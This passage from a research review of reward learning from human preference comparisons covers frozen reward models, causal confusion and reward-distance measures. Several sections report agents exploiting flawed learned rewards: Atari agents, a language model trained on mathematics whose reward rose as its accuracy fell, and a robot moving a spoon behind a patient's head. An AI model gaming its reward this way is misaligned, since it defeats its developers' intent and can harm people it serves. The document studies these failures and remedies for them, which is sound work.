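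The delivery game also did not test what people think about luck, because nothing in it happened by chance. The evidence that people prefer good decisions to good outcomes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they care about where a clip ends.

The regret formula is also harder to use in practice, because a program that fits a reward with it needs new values of V\* and Q\* every time it adjusts the reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* approximates these values by working out in advance what a set of policies would encounter (70 policies for the delivery game), then checking which does best under the current reward. This is manageable in a small grid, but much harder for a humanoid robot. With synthetic labels, the regret formula also did worse on answers based on partial return than the partial-return formula did on answers based on regret.

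### Leading raters to judge as the algorithm assumes

Researchers can try to get people to compare clips the way a formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits how people already compare them. The 2017 instruction to judge only what a clip shows did this to some extent. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026), tested this approach in the delivery game. They taught everyone the same true reward and changed only how people used it to compare clips.

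| Change | People per group | Significant shift towards partial return? | Significant shift towards segment regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the statistic beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach raters to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in the delivery game, then ask about another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Showing raters the statistic requires knowing the true reward, so it can only demonstrate that influence is possible. A more realistic method is to teach raters to work out either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", and have them practise with feedback. In the delivery game, training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return led to worse ones. The researchers attribute the worse rewards to the difficulty of identifying the reward with the partial-return formula.

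The simplest change was to replace "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes shifted people's answers slightly towards partial return, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect on them. Even so, the rewards learned from both sets of answers led to near-optimal driving more often.

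The team also tried new questions in a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make raters count luck as well as the decision, but it shifted their answers significantly towards segment regret, which leaves luck out.

Partial return is the more attractive target for reuse, because judgements of what happened in a clip do not depend on what the environment would have allowed next. But people seem to find it a less natural way to judge. On a scale from 1 to 7, raters trained in the delivery game gave 4.2 for how often they agreed with the partial-return rule and 6.3 for the regret rule. In the new spaceship game, which had different rewards, untrained raters followed segment regret more closely than trained raters followed partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest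 that developers might collect both kinds of answer. They could learn from partial-return answers that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from segment-regret answers that buying the ticket was a mistake.

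## Can the finished reward train a new agent on the same task?

In relearning, a new agent trains on the frozen reward model with the same feeding robot arm, spoon and patient. In theory this should be easy, because enough comparisons of the right kind determine the best policies for the original environment, whether people judge rewards or decisions. The new agent also has a head start, because it has the finished reward from its first step, while the first agent began with a random one.

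But real comparisons are limited in number, and they show only what the first agent happened to do.

### Comparisons from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues reported an early case of a learned reward failing to teach the task. When they collected every comparison at the start of training, their Pong agents rallied endlessly. The labels were synthetic, so rater mistakes cannot explain the result. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so its clips probably provided clear evidence that losing a point is bad but little evidence about winning one. An agent could then do well on the learned reward just by keeping the ball in play.

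A finished reward model has an advantage over this one because its comparisons also cover skilled play. However, most of those comparisons may show a competent agent, leaving too few of the clumsy play a new agent starts with. The 2017 Atari set-up made this more likely because it trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, the model was no longer training on any of the 500 that showed an untrained agent.

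### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

For each of their nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run with the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with the original procedure, in which the reward model kept learning alongside the agent. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

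In these three games, the model's predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The new agents were therefore learning to exploit errors in the reward.

The team included these three games in its tests because they are hard to explore, which may help explain the failures. In such games, the first agent sees only a small part of what is possible, and the comparisons cover even less. The researchers report no similar collapse in the other six games, so a frozen reward can work. But they picked the reward model from the best run each time, which should have favoured reuse.

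### Why online feedback hides the problem

The same reward models had trained good agents the first time because new comparisons kept correcting them. Suppose an agent learns that jumping beside a ladder earns a high predicted reward, and soon spends 30% of its time doing so. The program draws clips at random from recent play, so about half of the new pairs (1 − 0.7² = 51%) include at least one clip of the jumping. Raters prefer clips in which something useful happens, so the predicted reward for jumping falls and the agent tries something else. If the agent jumped only 1% of the time, about 2% of pairs would show it, but the jumping would also do little harm.

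Online feedback therefore concentrates on whatever exploit the agent is currently using. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a system learns from examples chosen to fool it. Even with online feedback, they sometimes saw the game score drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards.

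The first agent can thus succeed with a reward model that is wrong about most of the game, as long as people correct the model's errors in the situations the agent reaches. A new agent starts from different random weights and may find an exploit that the first agent never tried, and if the reward model is frozen, nobody corrects the error that allows it.

Something similar happens with language models. *Cooper* (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems using a fixed reward model. After about 120 steps, the language model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. When the researchers kept updating the reward model during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%.

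Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model unchanged and add penalties to correct for its flaws. A language model periodically reads the responses produced in training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. The method still helped after the team retrained the reward model on the habits the language model had found. This suggests that correcting the known exploits is not enough to make a reward model safe to freeze.

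### Better first agents, worse successors

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of relearning. Its main experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that gets reward for running forward and loses some for using large joint forces. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The comparisons were spread over 50 rounds, and the agent trained between rounds.

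The researchers varied only the agent's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps (20,000 to 160,000 per round), and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new agents on each, 50 in all.

With more training, the original agents performed better, but the new agents trained on their rewards performed worse. Most earlier studies judged the method by the original agent alone, and a developer who did the same would pick the setting with the least reusable reward.

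McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips is responsible. Suppose the original agent needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well. With 20,000 steps per round, learning takes 40 of the 50 rounds, so about 1,600 of the 2,000 comparisons use clips of an agent that is still learning. With 160,000 steps per round, learning takes only five rounds, so about 200 comparisons use such clips and the other 1,800 use clips of an agent that already runs well.

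The data fit this account. The clips in an example dataset from the 1-million-step setting covered the whole range of true rewards, while those in one from the 8-million-step setting were mostly at the high end. A reward model fitted to the second dataset may distinguish good runs from slightly better ones but give poor guidance to an agent that can barely stand. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers changed the mix of clips only by changing the length of training. A direct test would be to add clips of clumsy running to the 8-million-step data and check whether the new agents performed better.

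Two different failures could also explain the HalfCheetah result. The new agents may have found exploits, as in Atari, or good running may still have earned the highest learned reward but the agents were too clumsy to learn it. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) criticise judging a reward by training a policy on it, because the result depends on how well the training works as well as on the reward, and because the training takes a lot of computing. Recording the learned reward alongside the true one, as Ibarz and colleagues did, helps to tell the two failures apart. If the learned reward rises while the true reward falls, the reward is at fault, but if both stay low, the new agent may have failed to learn.

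### Two rooms and a gap in the wall

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment removes this ambiguity. In it, a wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent receives reward for staying inside. The original agent learned in the usual way from 2,500 synthetic comparisons. The researchers then calculated a nearly optimal policy for the frozen reward directly instead of training a new agent, so poor learning could not cause any failure.

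With a single reward network, some new policies did substantially better than the original agent, but almost as many did substantially worse, with a true return near zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so comparing their scores would not have revealed this difference.

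The original agents spent most of their time inside, so few comparisons showed the outside room and the data barely constrained the rewards there. Single networks sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any cell inside. McKinney and colleagues call these errors "reward delusions". The original agents could miss such a cell because they rarely went outside, but the new policy was calculated using the rewards of every cell, so it went to the cell with the highest reward.

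An ensemble helps because its members tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the inside cells have a learned reward of 10, and one of the five networks gives an outside cell 15 while the other four give it 0. The average for that cell is 3, so the new policy stays inside. Averaging doesn't help if all five networks make the same mistake.

Longer training did not hurt the new agents in a third environment, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching another. More training at first improved both the original and new agents, then made little difference, and the new agents did slightly better throughout. However, after 400,000 steps the learned rewards began to move away from the true reward, according to a measure that ignores scale and potential shaping. A learned reward can therefore become less accurate without producing worse policies.

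McKinney and colleagues suggest that the original agent in such a small grid either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. In the first case, people have had the chance to correct any exploit the original agent found, so a new agent has no better one left to find.

The evidence is limited. McKinney and colleagues presented the study at a workshop, used only synthetic labels, and tested only environments with simple true rewards. They warn that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes, and that ensembles and shorter training may not help there.

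### Rewards that did train new agents

Later tests have been more encouraging. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) tested frozen rewards on simulated two-legged and four-legged walkers, using synthetic labels. With an ordinary reward model, new agents on the four-legged walker ranged from worse to better than the original agent, depending on the number of comparisons. The paper's own method also makes the reward network encode the environment's dynamics. New agents trained on these rewards closely matched or exceeded both the original agents and agents trained on the true reward.

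One possible reason is that learning the dynamics doesn't require comparisons, so the network can use all of the agent's experience, including the large majority that nobody judged. This may help it give more sensible rewards to unfamiliar behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, begin with a hand-written reward and use comparisons to correct it:

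repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the hand-written reward ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the fitting procedure pushes the correction toward zero. If it ranks them wrongly, the procedure favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. This targets the usual cause of reward hacking, which is too high a reward for bad behaviour.

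The researchers tested the repaired rewards on newly initialised policies, citing McKinney and colleagues' results as their reason. They used three simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. The new policies were near-optimal in all three. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

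The insulin result suggests that a reward may be reliable only for a limited amount of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies that were used to repair the reward. This advice is sensible, but it limits the use of a stronger learning algorithm, which could find the same exploits in fewer steps.

These results are consistent with the earlier failures. The hand-written part of the reward gives reasonable scores to much of the behaviour that nobody compared, whereas a network with random initial weights starts with no information about the task. The method failed to reach near-optimal performance in a small grid world when the researchers replaced the hand-written reward with a randomly initialized network. The relearning tests also used synthetic labels and only three random seeds.

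### Is a reward that works only once still a reward?

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method has not really learned a reward function if the reward it produces cannot train a new agent. At most, they say, the method learns one policy from preferences, with the reward providing "a helpful inductive bias during training".

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents with the highest learned reward played badly. The learned reward therefore did not correctly specify the task, even though it had helped to train a good agent.

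However, relearning is too strict as a general test, because a reward can describe the right goal and still be hard to learn from. Enduro's own score is plainly a reward function, yet the 2017 learner learned poorly from it. It matters more whether the behaviour that earns the most reward is good, and relearning provides evidence about that only if the new agent learns well.

Many uses don't require relearning. The robot that learned backflips, for example, was a success whether or not its reward could train another robot. Someone who wants one robot to do one task can keep the policy and delete the reward, and McKinney and colleagues accept that this may be fine if the policy only has to work passably well in its training environment. A factory with a hundred identical robots can copy the policy to each of them.

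Relearning matters when someone wants to change the learner, for example to use a better algorithm or a different kind of network. It also matters if the original agent keeps training after people stop comparing clips, because its reward is then frozen too. Language model developers routinely train against frozen rewards, but with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model.

### Training without a reward for each step

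Developers who need only the policy could avoid producing a reusable reward. *PAWS* still fits a network to comparisons, but doesn't use its outputs for individual steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on those outputs, even though many ways of dividing a clip's total among its steps fit the comparisons equally well.

*PAWS* instead adds up the network's outputs over each stored clip and trains the policy to imitate the clips, giving more weight to those with higher totals. The weight is proportional to exp(total/λ), so a smaller λ shifts more of the weight to the clips with the highest totals. With λ = 1, a clip with a total of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0.

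On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, *PAWS* succeeded 78% of the time with 500 synthetic comparisons, while the other methods averaged between 57% and 74%. To see whether the clip totals were responsible, the researchers also trained policies using the network's outputs for single steps:

| Comparisons | Simple network, clip totals | Simple network, single steps | Transformer, clip totals | Transformer, single steps |
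|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 40% | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 67% | 78% | 63% |

In another test, they fitted the network to 64-step clips and used shorter clips to train the policy. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. So the network's scores were more useful for whole clips than for short parts of them, which is a problem for any agent, including a new one, that trains on step-by-step rewards.

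The experiment favoured clip totals because the stored clips came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout. *PAWS* gives every action in a clip the same weight and would do less well if clips mixed good and bad actions. In the small test with human labels, it succeeded at pressing a button 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 55% for the best older method, a difference well within the margin of error. It succeeded at opening a door 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 77%.

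A new policy can learn from the same clips and weights without collecting new experience. This avoids the main danger of relearning, because the network never has to score behaviour outside the stored data. However, because the policy learns by imitating stored behaviour, it is unlikely to find anything much better.

*SP3O* has no reward model. At each update, the current policy produces new trajectories, the program cuts them into clips, and 50 simulated evaluators judge each pair of clips. The program inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to turn their votes into an estimated gap between the two clips. If 37 of the 50 prefer clip A, the gap is log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The program then makes the actions in A more likely if A wins and less likely if it loses, by an amount that depends on the gap.

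The researchers tested *SP3O* on three simulated robots, with 100 random seeds for each setting. They compared it with three other methods that use no reward model and judge whole trajectories. With the longest trajectories, *SP3O* did best on all three robots for at least one of the clip lengths tried. When the researchers trained a language model to produce less toxic text, *SP3O* did better than one rival method and about as well as another. None of these tests included a method with a reward model, so they don't show whether removing the reward model improves the policy.

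*SP3O* also needs far more feedback. By a rough calculation from the published settings, training a robot with 1,000-step trajectories and 50-step clips takes 900 pairs per update. With 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, that is 4.5 million answers, compared with 700 human comparisons per robot task in 2017. *SP3O*'s developers acknowledge that it is practical only where feedback is easy to get, and suggest getting it from rules or another AI system. A second agent trained this way would need new answers about its own behaviour throughout training.

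## Why can a reward that predicts comparisons well still produce bad behaviour?

A quicker way to check a frozen reward than training new agents on it is to set some comparisons aside before fitting and count how often the reward model predicts them correctly. But these comparisons show the same kind of behaviour as those used for fitting, while an agent trained on the reward looks for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no comparison showed.

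### Accurate rewards, failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how badly a policy can behave when its reward model predicts comparisons accurately. They used a simulated arm that has to touch a target (Reacher) and two simulated care tasks, feeding a person with a spoon (Feeding) and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). To get runs of varied quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair among 324 runs by their true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained one policy on that model and another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

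| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of first policy | Learned reward of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In the last two columns, each reward model gives the worse policy a higher total reward than the better one. Poor training of the policy was therefore not the cause, and a stronger learning algorithm would not have helped.

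On HalfCheetah, the running robot, by contrast, the policy's learning algorithm was at fault. The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the one trained on the true reward, but the reward model scored the better policy far higher (816 against 191). Tien and colleagues point out that the true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input.

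More comparisons helped in the Feeding task, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never rose above about 1%.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

In the Feeding data, nearly every run approached the mouth from in front of the face. Let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front and negative behind, and suppose the true reward is −|d|. A learned reward of −d agrees with it everywhere in front of the face, so both give −20 at 20 centimetres and 0 at the mouth. But if the spoon goes 20 centimetres past the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20.

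The real reward model made this error. It had learned to reward reducing the signed distance instead of the absolute distance, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. The unseen comparisons could not reveal the error because, like the training comparisons, they seldom showed a spoon behind a head.

Tien and colleagues call such errors causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on a pattern that correlates with good behaviour in the data but does not make the behaviour good. In Feeding, the model used a relevant input in the wrong way, while in Reacher it used irrelevant inputs. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the reward model also received the joint angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. Faster joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher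 rewards in the data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight.

A small weight can cause bad behaviour if the agent can make the input very large. With a weight of 0.05, for instance, a speed of 2 adds only 0.1 to the reward, but a speed of 100 adds 5. The trained arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it ranked a folded arm spinning quickly above both.

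Removing the irrelevant inputs, or distractors, greatly improved the Reacher policy, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error came from an input the reward model needed.

Itch Scratching was harder to repair. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to identify a scratch, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and error-free labels. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. This fix requires the designer to write the difficult part of the reward by hand.

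### Wrong labels and hidden food

The labels in these experiments had no mistakes. When Tien and colleagues instead simulated a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet the policies became much worse. The reward models were still at least as accurate on unseen comparisons as those trained on perfect labels. In theory, mistakes of this kind make it possible to infer the size of reward differences, but that result assumes unlimited data. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

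Hiding information from the reward model was just as harmful. In another Feeding experiment, the researchers removed the inputs that describe the food, such as how much had reached the mouth or the floor. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the inputs. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so results for this task depend a good deal on the set-up.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without these inputs, so only the reward model needed them.

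Further comparisons during training corrected such errors in the Atari experiments, but when Tien and colleagues tried this, the policies remained poor. In each of 50 rounds, they drew ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training both networks. They describe this test as preliminary, and it doesn't show why the Atari agents did better.

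### Reward confusion in fixed datasets

Often the only data are stored runs, so people can't be asked to compare new behaviour. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks to study this case in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent walks and calms when it stands still. Runs that go straight to the goal and stop there end with calm water, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. In another task, the agent has to fetch a key that is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

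Their remedy, IMPEC, keeps a sorted list of runs. It picks the stored run whose rank would give the most information about the reward network's weights, then collects comparisons with runs on the list until the new run's place is clear. Each run's place implies a comparison with every other run. Sorting 100 runs by repeated halving takes fewer than 600 questions and gives up to 4,950 comparisons. However, one wrong answer can misplace a run and create many wrong comparisons, and Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their tests low.

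In a task with lava, IMPEC's agents earned 17.7 on average, while agents trained in the ordinary way earned 8.7, mainly because the ordinary reward models learned the wrong goal more often. The difference was small in the key task (11.5 against 10.6), and every method did badly in a task that required finding the right door. The statistical evidence is weak because each method had only five runs.

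Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and an ordinary reward model working from camera images learned the colour. In the picking task, it ranked 83% of comparisons correctly, but only 17% after the researchers swapped the colours. In the pulling task, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%.

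ReCouPLe represents each run as a vector and uses a fixed language model to turn a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into another vector. It then splits the run's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training pushes the part along the reason to account for the preference. The stricter version of the method also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the perpendicular part. Trained on four tasks together, this version scored 96% for picking and 98% for pulling after the colour swap.

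Training on all four tasks also helped. The larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, and an ordinary model trained on all four without reasons already reached 53% and 59%. The method also doesn't need a reason for every comparison. In a version without images, accuracy on picking after the swap was 54% without reasons, 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, and 82% with reasons for all of them. However, a program wrote the reasons, and people might give vague or mistaken ones.

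Reward models for text can make the same kind of error. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a model was trained to pick the odd one out in lists where, for example, four of the five items were fruits. On lists of other foods it often did no better than guessing, probably because it had learned to pick whatever was not a fruit. Adding unlabelled lists of other foods to its training corrected this. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead tries to filter out features that don't affect a response's quality, such as its length, before the model computes a reward.

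### How small an error is small enough?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem mathematically. An online summary by Lukas Fluri sets out the definitions. The expected error of a learned reward R̂ is its average distance from the true reward R over the training data, as a share of the true reward's range:

error = average of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / (max R − min R)

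Policy regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst:

policy regret = (best return − return of the policy) / (best return − worst return)

The training data are safe for an error ε and a regret limit L if no reward model with an error of at most ε can lead to a policy with regret of L or more.

One theorem is reassuring. If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, there is always an error small enough to make the data safe. As the error approaches zero, the reward model has to be right about even the rarest action. A sufficient condition is

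ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in the data) × L

The smallest probability causes the trouble. Suppose a feeding robot faces the same choice again and again (the numbers are invented):

| Action | True reward | Learned reward | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the food gently | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.9% |
| Jab the spoon at the face | 0 | 2 | 0.1% |

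The expected error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, or 0.2% of the reward's range. The reward model correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different actions drawn from these data. But it gives the jab the highest reward, so the trained policy always jabs and has a regret of 1, the worst possible.

If the learned reward for jabbing were 1, jabbing would already tie with offering the food gently, so only an error below 0.001 rules this out. The formula gives a slightly stricter limit of 0.0007. With a million combinations of state and action instead of three, at least one has a probability of a millionth or less, so the formula would require an error below one part in a million.

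Developers can't usually reach such low errors, so it is more realistic to take the error as given and ask which data are safe. Fluri and colleagues prove that data are unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only states and actions that make up less than a share ε of the data. Sometimes no data are safe. If ε is 1% and 100 bad policies have no states and actions in common, the data cannot give every one of them a share above 1%.

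The summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The chatbot could give a harmful answer in countless styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will rarely appear in the training data. The reward model can overrate one of these rare styles with almost no effect on its error.

These are worst-case results, like the theorem about changed dynamics. But in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, networks did sometimes learn bad rewards that were consistent with their data.

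### Do penalties for leaving the starting policy help?

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy discourages rare actions but does not always prevent bad behaviour. If the reward model is accurate enough, the penalty guarantees a policy with less regret than the starting one, unless the starting policy is already the best under the true reward and the penalty combined. However, Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error in the reward model, some data remain unsafe despite the penalty. When people compare responses from the starting model, the usual KL penalty for language models fails in the worst case if, for every prompt, that model gives some bad response a low enough probability.

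Suppose the feeding robot's starting policy chooses the three actions at the frequencies in the table. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the best policy under the learned reward jabs 98% of the time. With β = 1, it jabs only 0.3% of the time, but it offers food gently only 62% of the time, up from 50% at the start. If the learned reward for a jab were 10 instead of 2, the policy would jab 91% of the time even with β = 1. The expected error would still be only 1%, and the reward model would rank just as many pairs correctly.

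The KL penalty is a weak defence against very rare actions because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. When an action becomes almost certain, the penalty is about 6.9β if its starting probability was one in a thousand and 13.8β if it was one in a million. The learned reward can overrate the rarer action a thousand times as much for the same expected error, but the penalty only doubles.

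Tien and colleagues instead tried penalising the agent for behaving differently from the training data. They trained a second network to distinguish behaviour in the comparisons from behaviour during policy training, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the second network as well.

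### What each test of a reward misses

Held-out accuracy can mislead even if the options to be judged are of the same kind as before. Suppose a reward model picks the best of five responses to each prompt. Five responses form ten pairs, so a model that orders 96% of pairs correctly could have one wrong pair on 40% of prompts, and each time that pair could include the best response. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives the worst average loss for accuracy A and K options as

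(1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2

as a share of the full range of quality. For five options and 96% accuracy this is 0.4, and for ten options the accuracy rules out nothing. A similar problem affects the choice between reward models. The benchmark RewardBench 2 reports a correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models in support of using its scores to choose one, but with 113 candidates, any correlation below 0.987 is compatible with the worst possible choice.

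When the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the true weights are known, researchers can measure how close the learned weights are to them. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that this closeness may reveal little about how good the resulting behaviour is. In one example, a robot plans a curved path for a user who cares equally about shortness and smoothness, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimates of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to these. Yet on one route the first estimate lowers the user's reward by 0.08 and the second by 0.52, while on another the losses are 0.17 and zero. A tiny change in the weights can switch the robot to a different path, so even nearly perfect weights put no limit on the loss. Across three robot problems with random weights, the average correlation between closeness and reward was between 0.41 and 0.45.

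The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and check the policy's behaviour, but this takes a lot of computation and reveals little about how the reward would work in other settings. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks A first but C second, the agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

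Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Simply subtracting one from the other would not work, because potential shaping and a change of scale alter the numbers without changing the best policies. Their distance, EPIC, removes both. It begins by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·avg(s′) − avg(s) − γ·avg(all)

Here avg(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and landing in a random state, and avg(all) is the same average over random starting states.

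Take the spoon example with a potential of 10 at the mouth and 0 away from it, a discount of 0.9 and no reward apart from the shaping. Moving the spoon to the mouth earns 9, keeping it there earns −1, taking it away earns −10, and staying away earns 0. If both states are equally likely, the average reward for leaving the "away" state is 4.5, the average for leaving the mouth is −5.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The standard form of moving to the mouth is then

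9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0

so the shaping has disappeared. EPIC next draws a sample of transitions and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, which ignores their scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

A small EPIC distance limits policy regret under any dynamics, as long as the sample covers the transitions that the policies use. But the limit is loose, because it grows with the largest ratio of how often a policy makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the sample. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions and uniform sampling, that ratio could be as high as 40,000.

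The choice of sample matters in practice too. In a maze where an agent has to get round a wall, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a remote spot that it rates above the goal. They compared it with a reward learned from synthetic preferences:

| Reward | EPIC distance, random exploration | EPIC distance, expert runs | EPIC distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
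|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. With only random exploration or only expert runs, EPIC rates the disastrous reward as better. Mixing the two reveals the flaw because the expert gets past the wall and the random actions then lead away from the direct path.

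Tien and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the Feeding task. On the data used for fitting, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but on behaviour from policy training it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

EPIC's standard form also pairs states at random, so it can evaluate rewards on impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's output for such transitions has no basis in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the environment to restrict the comparison to roughly possible transitions. Its distance, DARD, predicted policy performance better than EPIC in two simulated settings, but it is less suitable if the dynamics will change.

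Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *STARC*, which is that EPIC's guarantee depends on the size of the reward numbers and so may mean little if the gap between the best and worst policies is small. STARC distances also ignore reward differences that average out over an action's possible results. For one given set of dynamics, they give both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with policy regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates from samples can still be far off. In Reacher, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90 instead of 0, although the distance still ranked a set of rewards in the expected order.

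All these distances require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, and trusting models more if they belong to a large group that agree. But like averaging an ensemble, this does not help if all the models make the same mistake, such as rewarding a spoon behind the person's head.

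## Can a learned reward be carried to a changed environment or a different task?

Even if the feeding robot's reward can train a second robot on the same task, the owner may want to change the spoon or the arm, or have the robot give the patient a drink. Giving a drink is a new goal, so even a perfect copy of the feeding reward would be wrong for it.

### Why a new goal needs new information

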